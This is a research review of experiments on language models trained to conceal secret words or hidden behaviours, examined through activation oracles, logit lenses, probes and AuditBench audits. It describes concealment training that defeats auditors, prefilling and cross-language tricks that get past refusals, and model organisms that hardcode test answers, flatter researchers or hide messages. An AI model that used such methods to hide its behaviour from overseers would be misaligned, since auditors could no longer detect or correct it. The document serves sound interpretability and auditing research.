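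This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict models don't recall the word on fixed replies. But the results for "book" showed that the lens is a poor guide to what the oracle can read. A similar rank also doesn't mean an equally strong signal, because the ranking depends on the direction of the difference vector and not its length. On fixed replies, the vector is about a fifth shorter in the strict models. The lens also averages over 200 activations, which brings out a faint signal if it is consistent, while the oracle reads one short reply at a time. A weaker signal could therefore keep its rank in the lens and still be too faint for the oracle.

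The strict models may instead represent the word as strongly as before, but in a form that the oracle reads less well. The researchers' main probe results can't settle this, because those probes are almost perfect in every condition and may distinguish individual models. Their tests of whether probes transfer between the two kinds of model address the question more directly.

Something else in the strict models' activations may also distract the oracle. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their decoder mostly named the secret word at token positions where it did not describe concealment (with words such as "hint" or "secret"). They suggest that one concept may crowd the other out of a short description. A strict model's readiness to refuse could likewise dominate what the oracle reports.

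The oracle's uncertainty is some evidence against this. If a different answer had displaced the secret word, the oracle should have been roughly as confident with the strict models as with the cooperative ones. Instead, the entropy of its guess, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, was higher with the strict models. It rose from 3.8 to 4.6 nats on fixed replies and from 2.6 to 5.7 on direct demands, where 5.7 nats is the entropy of an even choice among about 300 tokens.

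### Do unrelated questions show that the word is still stored?

On unrelated questions, all five words rank higher inside the oracle for the strict models than for the cooperative ones. This could mean that strict training leaves the stored trace of the word intact, and the strict models only retrieve it less when someone brings up the secret.

That argument works only if the oracle can detect a stored trace on unrelated questions, and it probably can't. Bersia and Gaintseva treat this condition as a control, where a correct answer would suggest that the oracle was guessing. The oracle didn't name the word in either kind of model. At the token where it names its guess, it also ranks the secret word similarly for the two pure models: 239 and 238 for "moon", and 1,164 and 1,166 for "flag". These are most likely the ranks it gives such words when it has no information about the secret. If the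 oracle reads nothing from either model, the comparison can't show whether one has a smaller trace.

The difference lens does detect a trace of the secret word on unrelated questions in the pure cooperative models. By this measure, strict training seems to have weakened the trace. The rank of "moon" falls from 352 in the cooperative model to 29,900 in the strict one, and the rank of "wave" falls from 716 to 64,200.

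But adding ordinary chat to a cooperative model's training data has a similar effect, without any additional concealment training. The difference vector also grows in both cases, from a length of about 10 to 17 with chat and 19 with strict training. The control examples in the strict data probably have much the same effect as the chat. They train the model to answer questions unrelated to the secret, which changes the activations in other ways and allows the model to leave the word out.

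The replies to hint requests are better evidence that strict models still store the word, since the lens finds most words about as easily in strict models as in less strict ones during these replies. Scoring how much each hint reveals would strengthen this evidence, but the researchers only classified replies as disclosures, refusals or neither.

It may be possible to measure the stored trace separately from recall by reading the activations at the tokens before the user's message. In a language model of this kind, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. These early activations, and any trace of the secret in them, are therefore the same whether the user goes on to ask for a hint, demand the word or ask about arithmetic. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that these tokens were the most informative in their Taboo models and that the assistant's turn was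 the least informative. They gave their decoder the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, so other positions might be more informative with another method.

Bersia and Gaintseva read activations only from the assistant's reply. Their strict models could therefore hold a clear trace of the word earlier in the conversation, where neither the oracle nor the lens was applied. Reading the early tokens in both kinds of model would show whether strict training weakens the stored trace. If the trace were equally strong in both kinds of model at the early tokens but weaker in the strict models' replies, that would be good evidence that strict training reduces recall of the word.

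### Could diluted data or chance explain the gap?

Hints make up a smaller share of the strict models' training data, and the results of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggest that this dilution alone could make the word harder to read.

The mixed models can be used to test whether dilution explains the result on fixed replies, because half of their training data is ordinary chat, which conveys nothing about the secret. The oracle found the word in 84% of fixed replies from the mixed cooperative models and 68% from the pure cooperative ones. If dilution were the explanation, the oracle should have done worse on the mixed models. Comparing the mixed cooperative models with the pure strict ones is also close to a fair control, because both learned from hints and a substantial amount of other material. The oracle found the word in 2% of fixed replies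 from the pure strict models, compared with 84% from the mixed cooperative ones. The amounts of other material may not match, but dilution is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Strict training probably didn't leave the models with fewer hints to learn from, because the researchers describe the refusals as an addition to the hint conversations.

Dilution may explain more in the other conditions. Adding chat lowered the oracle's success with the cooperative models from 94% to 78% on hint requests, from 74% to 40% on direct demands, and from 82% to 48% on silent thinking. The mixed cooperative models refused somewhat more often than the pure ones, but not often enough to account for these drops.

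Chance is an unlikely explanation for the oracle's results on fixed replies, even though the researchers used a single random seed. The cooperative model's word was easier to recover in all ten pairs, and the lowest figure for any cooperative model (34%, for the pure "leaf" model) is well above the highest for any strict model (13%, for the mixed "book" model). If strict training had no effect and each model in a pair were equally likely to have the higher figure, the cooperative model would have it in all ten pairs about one time in 1,000. The two pairs for each word share training data, so it is safer to count only the five words, which gives one in 32, although the size of the gap makes chance less likely than that.

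Chance is a more serious concern for the difference lens results on fixed replies, where some words rank higher in the strict model and others lower. Training several models per word would show whether strict training generally makes "flag" easier to find with the lens or did so only in these models.

Either the refusals or the control examples in the strict data might make the model recall the word less on a neutral reply. The refusals teach it to withhold the word, and the control examples teach it to behave normally on other topics. Training a model on hints and control examples, but no refusals, would separate the two effects, which more seeds would not do. Repeating the experiment on another base model would also be useful, because every result here comes from Qwen3-8B and an oracle that reads only layer 18.

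### Other models that could support a comparison

As of December 2026, *AuditBench* appears to be the only other published study that compares the same secrets under weaker and stronger concealment training and also reads the models' activations. Its SFT and KTO models hide behaviours instead of words.

The models of Finke and colleagues, which withhold hard-to-find flaws in code, would suit a third comparison. They strengthened the concealment in stages in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. After the first stage, ten rounds of prompting by a weaker model got it to report 45% of the hard flaws. After the second stage, which added KTO and further SFT, the same prompting got it to report none. The third stage made the concealment harder to undo by fine-tuning. After brief training on unrelated chat, the second-stage model reported 23% of the hard flaws and the third-stage model reported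 3%.

Resistance increases more clearly across these stages than from cooperative to strict, and the chain of thought shows that the final model still finds the flaws about as often as the original. Finke and colleagues have released the models but didn't test methods that read activations. Such a test would need to use activations from before the model starts to reason, because after that the model has often written the flaw in its chain of thought, and a decoder could get the answer from the text.

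## Whether the secret moves, and where concealment acts

When cooperative and strict models processed the same neutral reply, Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle rarely found the secret word in the strict ones. But the oracle read only layer 18, and only the tokens of that reply. It would have failed whether strict training had moved the word somewhere else in the network or the model had stopped recalling it.

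### Four kinds of move

A secret can move to another layer, another token position or another direction in activation space. It can also stay in the same place but appear only on other prompts, which is reduced recall under another name. Different measurements would show each of these:

| What changes | What researchers would find in the strongly concealing models |
|---|---|
| Layer | Probes fitted separately at every layer work best at a different depth than in the weakly concealing models |
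| Token position | Probes fitted separately at every position work best on different tokens |
| Direction | At the same layer and position, a probe from the weakly concealing models fails and a newly fitted one succeeds |
| Prompts | The old probe still works, but on fewer kinds of prompt |

A method that reads only one middle layer can detect some changes in where a model adds the secret, but not others. Anything an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose a weakly concealing model adds "moon" at layer 12, and a researcher reads layer 18. If stronger training makes the model add the word at layer 8 instead, the researcher still finds it. If stronger training moves the addition to layer 24, the researcher no longer finds the word at layer 18, although a reading at layer 27 would find it.

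### Do probes still work after strict training?

Bersia and Gaintseva's probe transfer test is the most direct evidence on whether the secret's direction in the activations changes. They sorted their activations into 16 groups, one for each combination of cooperative or strict training, pure or mixed data, and four types of prompt (all except the unrelated questions). At layers 4, 8, 18 and 33, they trained a probe to tell the five secret words apart in one group, then tested it on every other group. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

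At each layer, 64 of the 240 pairings apply a probe from cooperative models to strict ones, and another 64 do the reverse. Bersia and Gaintseva describe the transfer between groups as strong, but don't give an average for either set of pairings. This is evidence against strict training having moved the words to completely unrelated directions, because the probes would then have scored close to 20%.

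A partial change is harder to rule out. In the earlier example with a "moon" and a "leaf" model, a probe was right with probability Φ(a), where a is the signal's strength relative to the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If strict training rotates the direction that separates them by an angle θ, the old probe detects only the part of the signal that still lies along the old direction. With equal noise in all directions, its accuracy is

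Φ(a cos θ)

The effect depends heavily on how strong the signal was to begin with:

| Rotation | Accuracy if a = 2 | Accuracy if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 80° | 63.6% | 85.1% |

Bersia and Gaintseva's probes average over whole replies, which reduces noise, so they could transfer almost perfectly even after a rotation of 60°. The margin would show the change, because at that angle the old probe separates the two models by only half as much as a newly fitted probe would.

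The other problem is that a probe may recognise particular models instead of their secret words. In 48 of the 240 pairings, the test group contains the same five models as the fitting group, with different prompts, so success there is weak evidence that the probe detects the word. A probe that transfers from cooperative models to strict ones can't have memorised the strict ones, but it could still detect a quirk that both models with the secret "leaf" picked up from similar hint conversations, such as a tendency to describe autumn scenes.

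The main probe results give some reason to suspect that the probes detect a small, constant shift caused by the fine-tuned weights rather than a recalled word. On unrelated questions, those probes were right 99.7% of the time at layer 9 and 98.3% at layer 27. A recalled word should show up best after the model has worked out what the prompt is about, whereas a constant shift could be present from the first layers and would be easiest to detect before later layers add much else. If a probe transfers well at layer 4 of a 36-layer network, it may be picking up such a shift.

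The transfer results are therefore good evidence that something the models learned from the hints keeps roughly the same direction after strict training, but weaker evidence that the word itself does. Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing two independent sets of hints for each word, then fitting the probe on cooperative models trained on one set and testing it on strict models trained on the other.

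The probes also transferred between types of prompt, including hints and refusals. This is surprising if strict models don't recall the word when they refuse. Either a trace remains that is too faint for the oracle to read, or the probes are detecting a quirk present on every prompt.

One word, "leaf", may show a reversal of sign. When users demanded the word, the difference logit lens ranked it 13th in the pure cooperative model and about 141,600th of 151,936 tokens in the pure strict one. In the mixed pair, its rank fell from 57th to about 144,300th. The average rank by chance would be about 76,000th. Ranks this close to the bottom could mean that strict training pushes the activations away from "leaf", in which case a researcher could still find the word by looking at the lowest-ranked tokens. But with five words, at least one would rank this low by chance about 30% of the time, and the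 two "leaf" models share training data.

### How much the layer and the token matter

Nobody has mapped a strict model's secret layer by layer and compared it with a cooperative model's. But Karvonen and colleagues tested how much an oracle's success depends on the layer it reads. They trained their oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. On simple classification questions, such as whether a headline is about China, the oracles did well at all three depths, and also at two depths they weren't trained on, a third and two thirds of the way through.

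Results on the secret-keeping models depended more on the choice of layer. For Taboo, User Gender and Secret Side Constraint, the oracles did better with activations from halfway through the network than from three quarters of the way through. On classification, they did much worse with activations from the start of the network and a tenth of the way in. Karvonen and colleagues think this is probably because early layers contain less of the relevant information and the oracles weren't trained on activations from them. A decoder's failure at a layer therefore doesn't show that the secret is absent there.

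Bersia and Gaintseva's choice of layer 18 was reasonable, because it is halfway through Qwen3-8B. But if strict training moved the layer where the word is easiest to read from there to layer 27, three quarters of the way through, their oracle would show the kind of drop they found. They could test this without more training, because their oracle was also trained on activations from about a quarter and three quarters of the way through. If it named the word at layer 27 in the strict models but not in the cooperative ones, that would be good evidence that the word had moved.

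Karvonen and colleagues also compared giving the oracle every token's activation with giving it only one. They picked a token where the secret was likely to be, such as the last token of a person's name for facts about that person. The full sequence worked better in every test except Taboo, where the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked better by itself. For User Gender, the last ten tokens gave 99.5% accuracy, slightly better than the full sequence's 97%.

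The marker, which comes before the reply, was the position that worked best in Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo test. Bersia and Gaintseva took activations only from the reply, so they did not test the marker on the strict models. A strict model might represent its word at the marker, then refuse and carry little of the word into the reply's tokens. An oracle that read only those tokens would miss the word. Repeating the comparison at the marker would show whether this happens.

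### Blocking the word near the output

A secret can also stay where it was while later layers stop it from reaching the output. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, which studied an earlier set of Taboo models, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B with one secret word each. They trained these models only on games in which the assistant gives hints and rejects wrong guesses, with no refusals in the data.

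When the "smile" model gave a hint, the logit lens assigned "smile" a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of the model's 42. This probability often peaked at tokens such as "a" or "the", where a noun could come next. The model never wrote "smile", so the word's probability must have dropped in the last few layers. This was a favourable example, however. When the researchers averaged the lens's output over whole replies at layer 32, the secret word ranked first in only 16.5% of replies across all 20 models, and in the top five in 35%.

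The drop doesn't prove that the last layers specifically block the word, because in any language model, middle layers may favour one word and later layers replace it with a better one. A direct test would be to switch off the fine-tuned weights in only the last few layers and see whether the model writes "smile".

Even without refusals in their training data, these models hardly ever disclosed their words. They never did so when asked plainly, and did so 2.4% of the time in response to adversarial prompts. When the researchers prefilled the reply after an empty prompt, the rate was 2%. Training on hints therefore seems to block the word by itself, and the usual training loss suggests why. Let s be the score a model gives to some token that is not the correct next one, and p the probability that results. The slope of the loss L with respect to that score is

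∂L/∂s = p

Training lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model has begun to infer that its secret is "gold", and in the middle of a hint it gives "gold" a probability of 0.3. The training text has a different word there, so the loss pushes "gold" down. The Spanish word "oro" might have a probability of 0.0001 in an English conversation, so the push on it would be 3,000 times weaker. The better the model learns the secret from English hints, the more training suppresses the English word, but it has little effect on the concept and its translations.

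The later Taboo models of Cywiński and colleagues, which did have refusals in their training data, fit this account. The researchers asked a "gold" model for its secret word in each of 20 other languages, both with and without a prefilled opening:

| | Asked for the English word | Asked for the word in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own opening | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tester prefills the opening | Usually gives a wrong word, such as "secret" | Reveals the word far more often |

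Writing the whole request in another language didn't help without prefilling either. The tester needs prefilling to get past the refusal and the other language to get past the block on one English token. The researchers regard this block as a peculiarity of Taboo training. It may well not apply to the User Gender and Secret Side Constraint models, which readily revealed their secrets after a prefilled opening.

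They also report that prefilling worked better on the Taboo models when they added random noise to the activations at layer 32, which could mean that the noise disrupts the block. This is much weaker evidence than the language result, because none of the ten openings they list had a success rate above 2%. In the other two models, noise made prefilling less effective.

The model seems to prepare the refusal before its reply starts. In the earlier example, before the model had started its hint, the logit lens ranked "gold" first and variants of "sorry" in the next three places. The secret and an apology were therefore both available at that point, and the model went on to give a hint.

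This helps to explain what strict training adds in Bersia and Gaintseva's models. Their cooperative models already avoided the word, probably through the same block on a single token, since they too learned from hints that never contain it. The strict models learned a different behaviour from the refusals in their training data. A refusal begins with the first word of the reply and makes a hint unnecessary. A habit of refusing could therefore affect every layer from the start of the reply. That fits the oracle's poor results better than a stronger block near the output, which would leave layer 18 unchanged.

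In the earlier Taboo models, prefilling succeeded 57.5% of the time when the model had first given three hints, compared with 2% after an empty prompt. Giving hints may have made the model recall its word strongly enough for the word to get past the block. But the model could also have worked out the word from its own hints, since a separate language model guessed the word 54.5% of the time from a single hint.

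### Oracles that fail on their own model's secret

Concealment can also appear to work because of a fault in the reader. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from their secret-keeping models, expecting them to become specialists in those models. They used the same training questions for every oracle and changed only the model that supplied the activations. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the word when the models replied to hint requests, averaged over the five words:

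| Models being read | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a model with another word | Oracle trained on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, pure | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, mixed | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, pure | 44% | 39% | 37% |

The first row shows that an oracle can fail to report a secret that the model still represents. All three kinds of oracle read activations from the same models, so the drop from 94% to 35% can't mean that those models had stopped representing their secret words.

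A test with two secrets supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a cooperative model on hints for both "leaf" and "moon", and had a "leaf" oracle and a "moon" oracle read its replies to hint requests. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011 and "moon" 0.239. The "moon" oracle gave "leaf" 0.069 and "moon" 0.143. Each oracle gave the word of the model it had been trained on a lower probability than the other oracle did.

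The oracle's training questions may explain this. They cover things like the sentiment of a review or the next few words of a web page, so the secret word is almost never the right answer. But a pure cooperative model's activations often carry a trace of its secret word even on unrelated text. An oracle trained on those activations does better if it learns to ignore the trace, and it may then ignore the word even when someone asks about it.

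This would also explain why the effect is smaller in the other two rows, since the difference lens found a much weaker trace on unrelated questions in the mixed and strict models. The explanation is incomplete, because the lens found no clear trace of "book" in the pure cooperative model, but the oracle trained on that model named the word only 45% of the time, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original. The strict models also had less room for a drop.

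Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the word is still present inside all five failing oracles, as it seemed to be in the "leaf" oracle described earlier. Probes on the oracles' own activations at layer 33 identified it in about 93% of replies to hint requests, almost as often as in the oracle trained on the original model. However, the probes average over the tokens of the oracle's answer, which weakens this evidence. If an oracle answers "tree" whenever the secret is "leaf", a probe can identify "leaf" from the word "tree".

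The results at other layers suggest that this happened. The researchers add the secret-keeping model's activations at the oracle's layer 18, but probes at the oracle's layer 4 were right about 98% of the time. Those activations can affect layer 4 only indirectly, mainly through the words the oracle has already written. The probes also chose among only five words, so they could have picked "leaf" by elimination when there was no sign of the other four.

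A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers switched off the oracle's fine-tuned weights in six layers at a time and measured the probability it gave to the secret word, using 20 hints per word from the pure cooperative models. Switching off layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words:

| Word | Oracle trained on the model itself | Same oracle without its updates in layers 18–23 | Oracle trained on the original model |
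|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

(The last column comes from about 300 hints per word, so the comparison with it is approximate.)

For "flag" and "moon", this brought the oracle almost to the level of the one trained on the original model. For the other three words, it closed about 30% to 50% of the gap. Switching off layers 12 to 17 also helped with every word, while switching off the last six layers made little difference. Without its updates in the first six layers, the oracle gave the secret word almost no probability, presumably because it no longer worked as an oracle.

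Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle processes the word but then fails to turn it into an answer. The failure may come earlier, since layers 18 to 23 are also the first to process the added activations. Either way, the information reaches the oracle, and weights learned in training keep it out of the answer.

The oracle's confidence would give an investigator little warning of this. On hints from the "leaf" model, the oracle trained on that model gave its top answer a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The oracle trained on the original model was slightly less confident in its top answer, at 0.80, but gave "leaf" 0.63. Reading the same activations with several oracles trained on different models would be a better check.

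Findings about training a model to evade activation readers may not apply to training that targets its outputs, and vice versa.

If the strict models represent their words in a new form, an oracle trained on one strict model might learn that form and use it to read another. On fixed replies, oracles trained on pure strict models with other words named the secret 2% of the time, no better than the oracle trained on the original model. But on fixed replies from the pure cooperative models, the same kind of training also cut the rate from 68% to 4%. The oracles seem to have lost a general ability to read neutral replies, so their failure on the strict models provides almost no evidence about where the word is.

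## Weak and strong concealment compared on hidden behaviours

Bersia and Gaintseva's strict models hid a single word and were hardly more resistant than the cooperative ones. The models in *AuditBench* hide patterns of behaviour. Their two kinds of concealment training differ more clearly in strength, since KTO models confess much less often than SFT models. White-box tools helped an automated auditor find the behaviour in SFT models that had learned it from documents, but not in KTO models. In another test, without an auditor, a decoder identified the behaviour at least five times as often in SFT models as in KTO models. Stronger concealment probably made the behaviour harder to read, although both results have other possible explanations.

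### Two adapters in one model

The benchmark has 56 main models, four for each of its 14 behaviours. Each model learned its behaviour from either chat transcripts or invented documents, and was then trained to conceal it with either SFT or KTO. Some of the behaviours are overt, such as flattering the user or trying to form an emotional bond. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one behaviour is to hide messages about AI welfare in the output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic training data.

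The researchers taught each behaviour with one LoRA adapter, froze it, and trained a second adapter to conceal the behaviour. They then added the two together. For an input x, a layer of the finished model computes

h = W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

where W₀ is the original weight matrix, B₁A₁ is the behaviour adapter and B₂A₂ is the concealment adapter. Concealment training can't change B₁A₁. This avoids a problem with the secret-word comparison, where the hints and refusals were part of the same training data and could compete for the same weights.

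The activations can still change. If the behaviour adapter adds 3 along some direction and the concealment adapter adds −2, only 1 remains for a decoder to detect. The concealment adapter also changes earlier layers, so the input x that reaches the behaviour adapter may differ too. The behaviour is therefore still stored in the frozen weights, but it may be weaker in the activations than before.

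The SFT and KTO versions also differ in adapter rank, not only in loss function. *WaXup* (2026), a study of how to train models to describe their own behaviour, uses a rank of 64 for the SFT adapters and 128 for the KTO adapters, so KTO training could make more complicated changes to the model. In both versions, the second adapter also learned some of the behaviour, because the concealment data included conversations that display it.

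Researchers with both adapters could make a finer comparison than SFT versus KTO. They could multiply the concealment adapter by 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on to produce a series of models with the same stored behaviour and increasing concealment, then read each model's activations.

### How the audits work

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and is instructed to find the hidden behaviour. In every audit, it can chat with the target model, set the system prompt and continue a conversation over several turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses. A language model given the correct answer counts the audit as a success if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target model and tool.

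They compared plain chat with 12 additional tools. Five of these need access to the model's internals:

- Sparse autoencoder features and logit lens predictions come from layer 50 of the model's 80 layers.
- An activation oracle describes activations from layer 40, with five answers for each token.
- Two steering tools add a vector to the activations at layer 40 and show the agent the changed reply. One vector pushes toward honesty and the other toward the state that a confession prefill produces.

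Only the oracle, the autoencoder and the logit lens read activations. The steering tools change activations, and the agent then interprets the text the model produces, so their success depends on what steering can make the model say.

The other seven tools are black-box methods. They include prefilling, user persona sampling and raw text completion, each in two versions. In the plain version, the agent writes every input itself. In the scaffolded version, a second language model writes up to 100 inputs at a time and the agent receives all the results.

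### White-box tools stop helping

With plain chat, the agent found the behaviour in 40.2% of audits of SFT document models and 33.5% of audits of SFT transcript models. White-box tools raised these figures to an average of 46.9% and 34.4%. With KTO models, the agent did worse on average with white-box tools than without them. The table shows the change from plain chat in percentage points:

| How the model learned its behaviour | SFT | KTO |
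|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | +0.9 | −3.8 |

These results come from the corrected KTO models, but chance could still explain part of the pattern. Each tool has 224 audits per type of model (14 models, 16 audits each), so a fall of 3.5 points is about eight fewer successes. It is safer to conclude that white-box tools didn't help with KTO models than that they did harm. The change from SFT to KTO is larger, at 10.2 points for document models and 4.7 for transcript models. If the audits were independent, the standard error of each of these differences would be about 5 points, so the evidence for a change is fairly convincing for document models but weak for transcript models.

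Success rates also varied widely between the tools included in these averages. Honesty steering lowered success on SFT document models by 11 points. If the average of 46.9% gives equal weight to all five white-box tools, the other four averaged about 51%. According to the March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, activation oracles were the best white-box tool and beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours in these models.

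One of those behaviours is scepticism toward specific AI regulations. The agent found it in one of 16 audits of the SFT document model using plain chat, eight using sparse autoencoders and 14 using activation oracles. The autoencoder returned features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. This is good evidence that the behaviour was readable in the activations. But the agent also found it in 15 audits with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so it didn't need the activations.

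No white-box tool helped reveal that the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user persona sampling revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the SFT document model and 14 of 16 audits of the SFT transcript model. The white-box reading tools used activations from 50 general questions, which are unlikely to bring up the concept of Anthropic researchers. In persona sampling, the model writes user messages and often invents a user who works at Anthropic.

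### The behaviour survives in raw text

Scaffolded text completion worked almost equally well on both kinds of document model. The agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, a difference of nine audits out of 224. These models learned their behaviours from documents, and apparently they still write about those behaviours when they continue a document. The concealment training used conversations and seems to have had little effect on document completion.

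This result rules out the simplest explanation for why the white-box tools failed, which is that KTO removed the knowledge. A KTO document model must represent something about its behaviour while it writes a passage describing that behaviour. The white-box tools instead read activations from chat prompts such as "What is your goal?", which a model can answer or deflect without representing the behaviour.

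A better test would have an oracle read activations while both kinds of model continue the same document. The document would have to stop before it mentions the behaviour, because the oracle could otherwise answer from the text. If the oracle identified the behaviour equally often in both kinds of model, KTO would have reduced recall only in conversation. If it still did worse on the KTO model, the behaviour would probably have become harder to read in general.

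There is no such way around concealment in transcript models. With KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. The tools' average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for SFT document models. Transcript models may never have learned to describe their behaviour in words, so a tool that looks for such a description could fail on them whether or not concealment training weakened anything.

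### A weaker signal or a misused tool?

Audit success measures readability only indirectly, since the agent has to notice the evidence, interpret it and submit the right guess. Let e be the share of audits in which a tool's output points to the behaviour, u the agent's success rate in those audits, and d its success rate in the others. Then

success = e·u + (1 − e)·d

Suppose plain chat succeeds 40% of the time, and d is slightly lower, at 35%, because reading unhelpful output takes time away from questioning the model. Strong concealment could then turn a useful tool into a harmful one in two different ways:

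| Case | e | u | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak concealment | 30% | 80% | 48.5% |
| Strong concealment, weaker signal | 5% | 80% | 37.3% |
| Strong concealment, same signal but less successful follow-up | 30% | 42.5% | 37.3% |

In the last case, the activations are as readable as before. The agent may see an oracle's hint about animal welfare, ask the model about it, and drop the idea when the model convincingly denies it. KTO trains a model to give such denials, so it could lower u without changing e.

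Agents often fail to use good tools well, a problem that *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. An agent given plain text completion never used it in two thirds of audits. With this plain version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Both versions use the same underlying attack, and most of the difference comes from how the agent used it.

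Agents also misread clear evidence. For a model that hardcodes the answers to test cases, the autoencoder returned a feature about input and output formats in programming competitions. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the hardcoding. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, described this directly, but agents mistook it for ordinary sycophancy.

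Other tools mislead agents. Steering models toward honesty often produces false confessions of misaligned goals. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Access to Petri lowered success on SFT document models by 5 points.

These problems occur with SFT models too, so they don't by themselves explain why white-box tools did worse on KTO models. Tool development may explain part of the gap, because the researchers adjusted their tools only on models with SFT concealment, 12 in total, covering six behaviours. They used these models to choose which autoencoder features to discard and how far a logit lens prediction must diverge from the final one to be worth showing. The best settings for KTO models could differ. The final SFT results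 also include these 12 models, which gives the tools a further advantage on SFT.

The researchers also ran two static evaluations to measure the tools without the agent. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 received all of a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the true behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. A target model counted as readable if Sonnet judged at least 10% of the pieces to be strong evidence.

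Comparing these scores between SFT and KTO models tests readability more directly than comparing audits, because the target model cannot persuade the agent to drop the right answer. But the 10% cutoff is crude. A fall in the share of useful output from 60% to 12% would not change whether the model counts as readable, but a fall from 11% to 9% would.

### Reading the behaviour without an auditor

Prasanna and colleagues compared the activations more directly, using the document models and a natural language autoencoder. They asked each model the benchmark's confession questions and prefilled the start of its response, for example with a private thought that breaks off just before naming a secret goal. They took the activation at the last prefilled token and had the verbalizer describe it. A language model then checked whether the description mentioned the specific behaviour. References to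 secrecy or hidden goals didn't count, because the prefilled text already contained them.

Hidden behaviours were less readable in SFT models than in document models with no concealment training, and less readable still in KTO models. The descriptions named the behaviour 32% to 41% of the time for SFT models, depending on the system prompt, and 5% to 6% of the time for KTO models.

This meets many of the conditions for a fair comparison. All the models started from Llama 3.3 70B and processed the same text, and the same verbalizer read all their activations. The result agrees with that of the fixed-reply test on secret words.

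The main weakness is that the activations are taken at the end of a prefilled opening, where they partly reflect the words the model is about to write. SFT models confess more often than KTO models, so the verbalizer may sometimes be reading an upcoming confession. Comparing only cases where neither model goes on to confess would remove this difference. The verbalizer also rarely mentioned the behaviour without a prefilled opening, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations.

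Another experiment suggests that the verbalizer's descriptions do measure something about the model's knowledge. Prasanna and colleagues trained fresh copies of Llama to imitate the secret-keeping models' replies to everyday requests, a process called distillation. The copies learned from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step as well as from the text. Copies of SFT models then confessed 65% of the time under the most direct system prompt, compared with 22% for the models they imitated. (The 65% is the average of each copy's highest rate during training.)

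The behaviours that appeared most often in the verbalizer's descriptions of the SFT models were generally the ones that those models' copies confessed to most. Across the 14 behaviours, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.89, depending on the system prompt. This correlation would be unlikely if the descriptions were mostly guesses.

Copies of KTO models confessed much less, at 7% on average. The emotional-bond behaviour, at 38%, accounted for much of that average. Some of those confessions are probably false, because a copy trained on a model with no hidden behaviour also claimed to have the emotional-bond behaviour 16.5% of the time.

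### Lost self-knowledge or better concealment?

To explain the KTO results, Prasanna and colleagues favour the view that these models have lost much of their introspective access. Alternatively, the models may conceal so habitually that the copies learn to conceal before they learn what there is to confess.

The paper also cites the audits, in which activation oracles improved the agent's success much more on SFT models than on KTO models. This evidence is weaker than the verbalizer's results, because the agent's follow-up questions could produce the same pattern.

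The KTO models provide some further support because they display their hidden behaviours on ordinary requests more often than the SFT models do, sometimes in strange ways. When asked to name a 2016 film set in a post-apocalyptic wasteland, the model that opposes AI regulation chose a *Star Wars* film and added remarks about technological governance. A model that understood its behaviour as a preference about regulation would be less likely to bring it up in an answer about films.

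The behaviour became more frequent after KTO, at least on everyday requests to the document models. This is evidence against the objection that KTO models are harder to audit because KTO weakened the behaviour.

But some copies of KTO models confessed more at first and then less as training continued. Prasanna and colleagues had seen the same pattern in copies of SFT models, and explained it as the copies learning the behaviour first and concealment later. By that reasoning, KTO models also pass on concealment to their copies, and Prasanna and colleagues accept that this could account for part of the gap.

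General damage to the model is another possible explanation. AuditBench reports that three of its corrected KTO document models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on following instructions. It also reports invented facts, off-topic digressions and occasional inappropriate content. If KTO distorts activations in general, a verbalizer built for the original Llama may read them less well, whatever they contain. Researchers could check this by measuring how often the verbalizer correctly describes the topic of an unrelated prompt. A similar drop there would point to a problem with the verbalizer.

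The training objective can affect readability even when it doesn't include concealment. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares 61 small models, each trained to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Readability still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, base model and reading tool.

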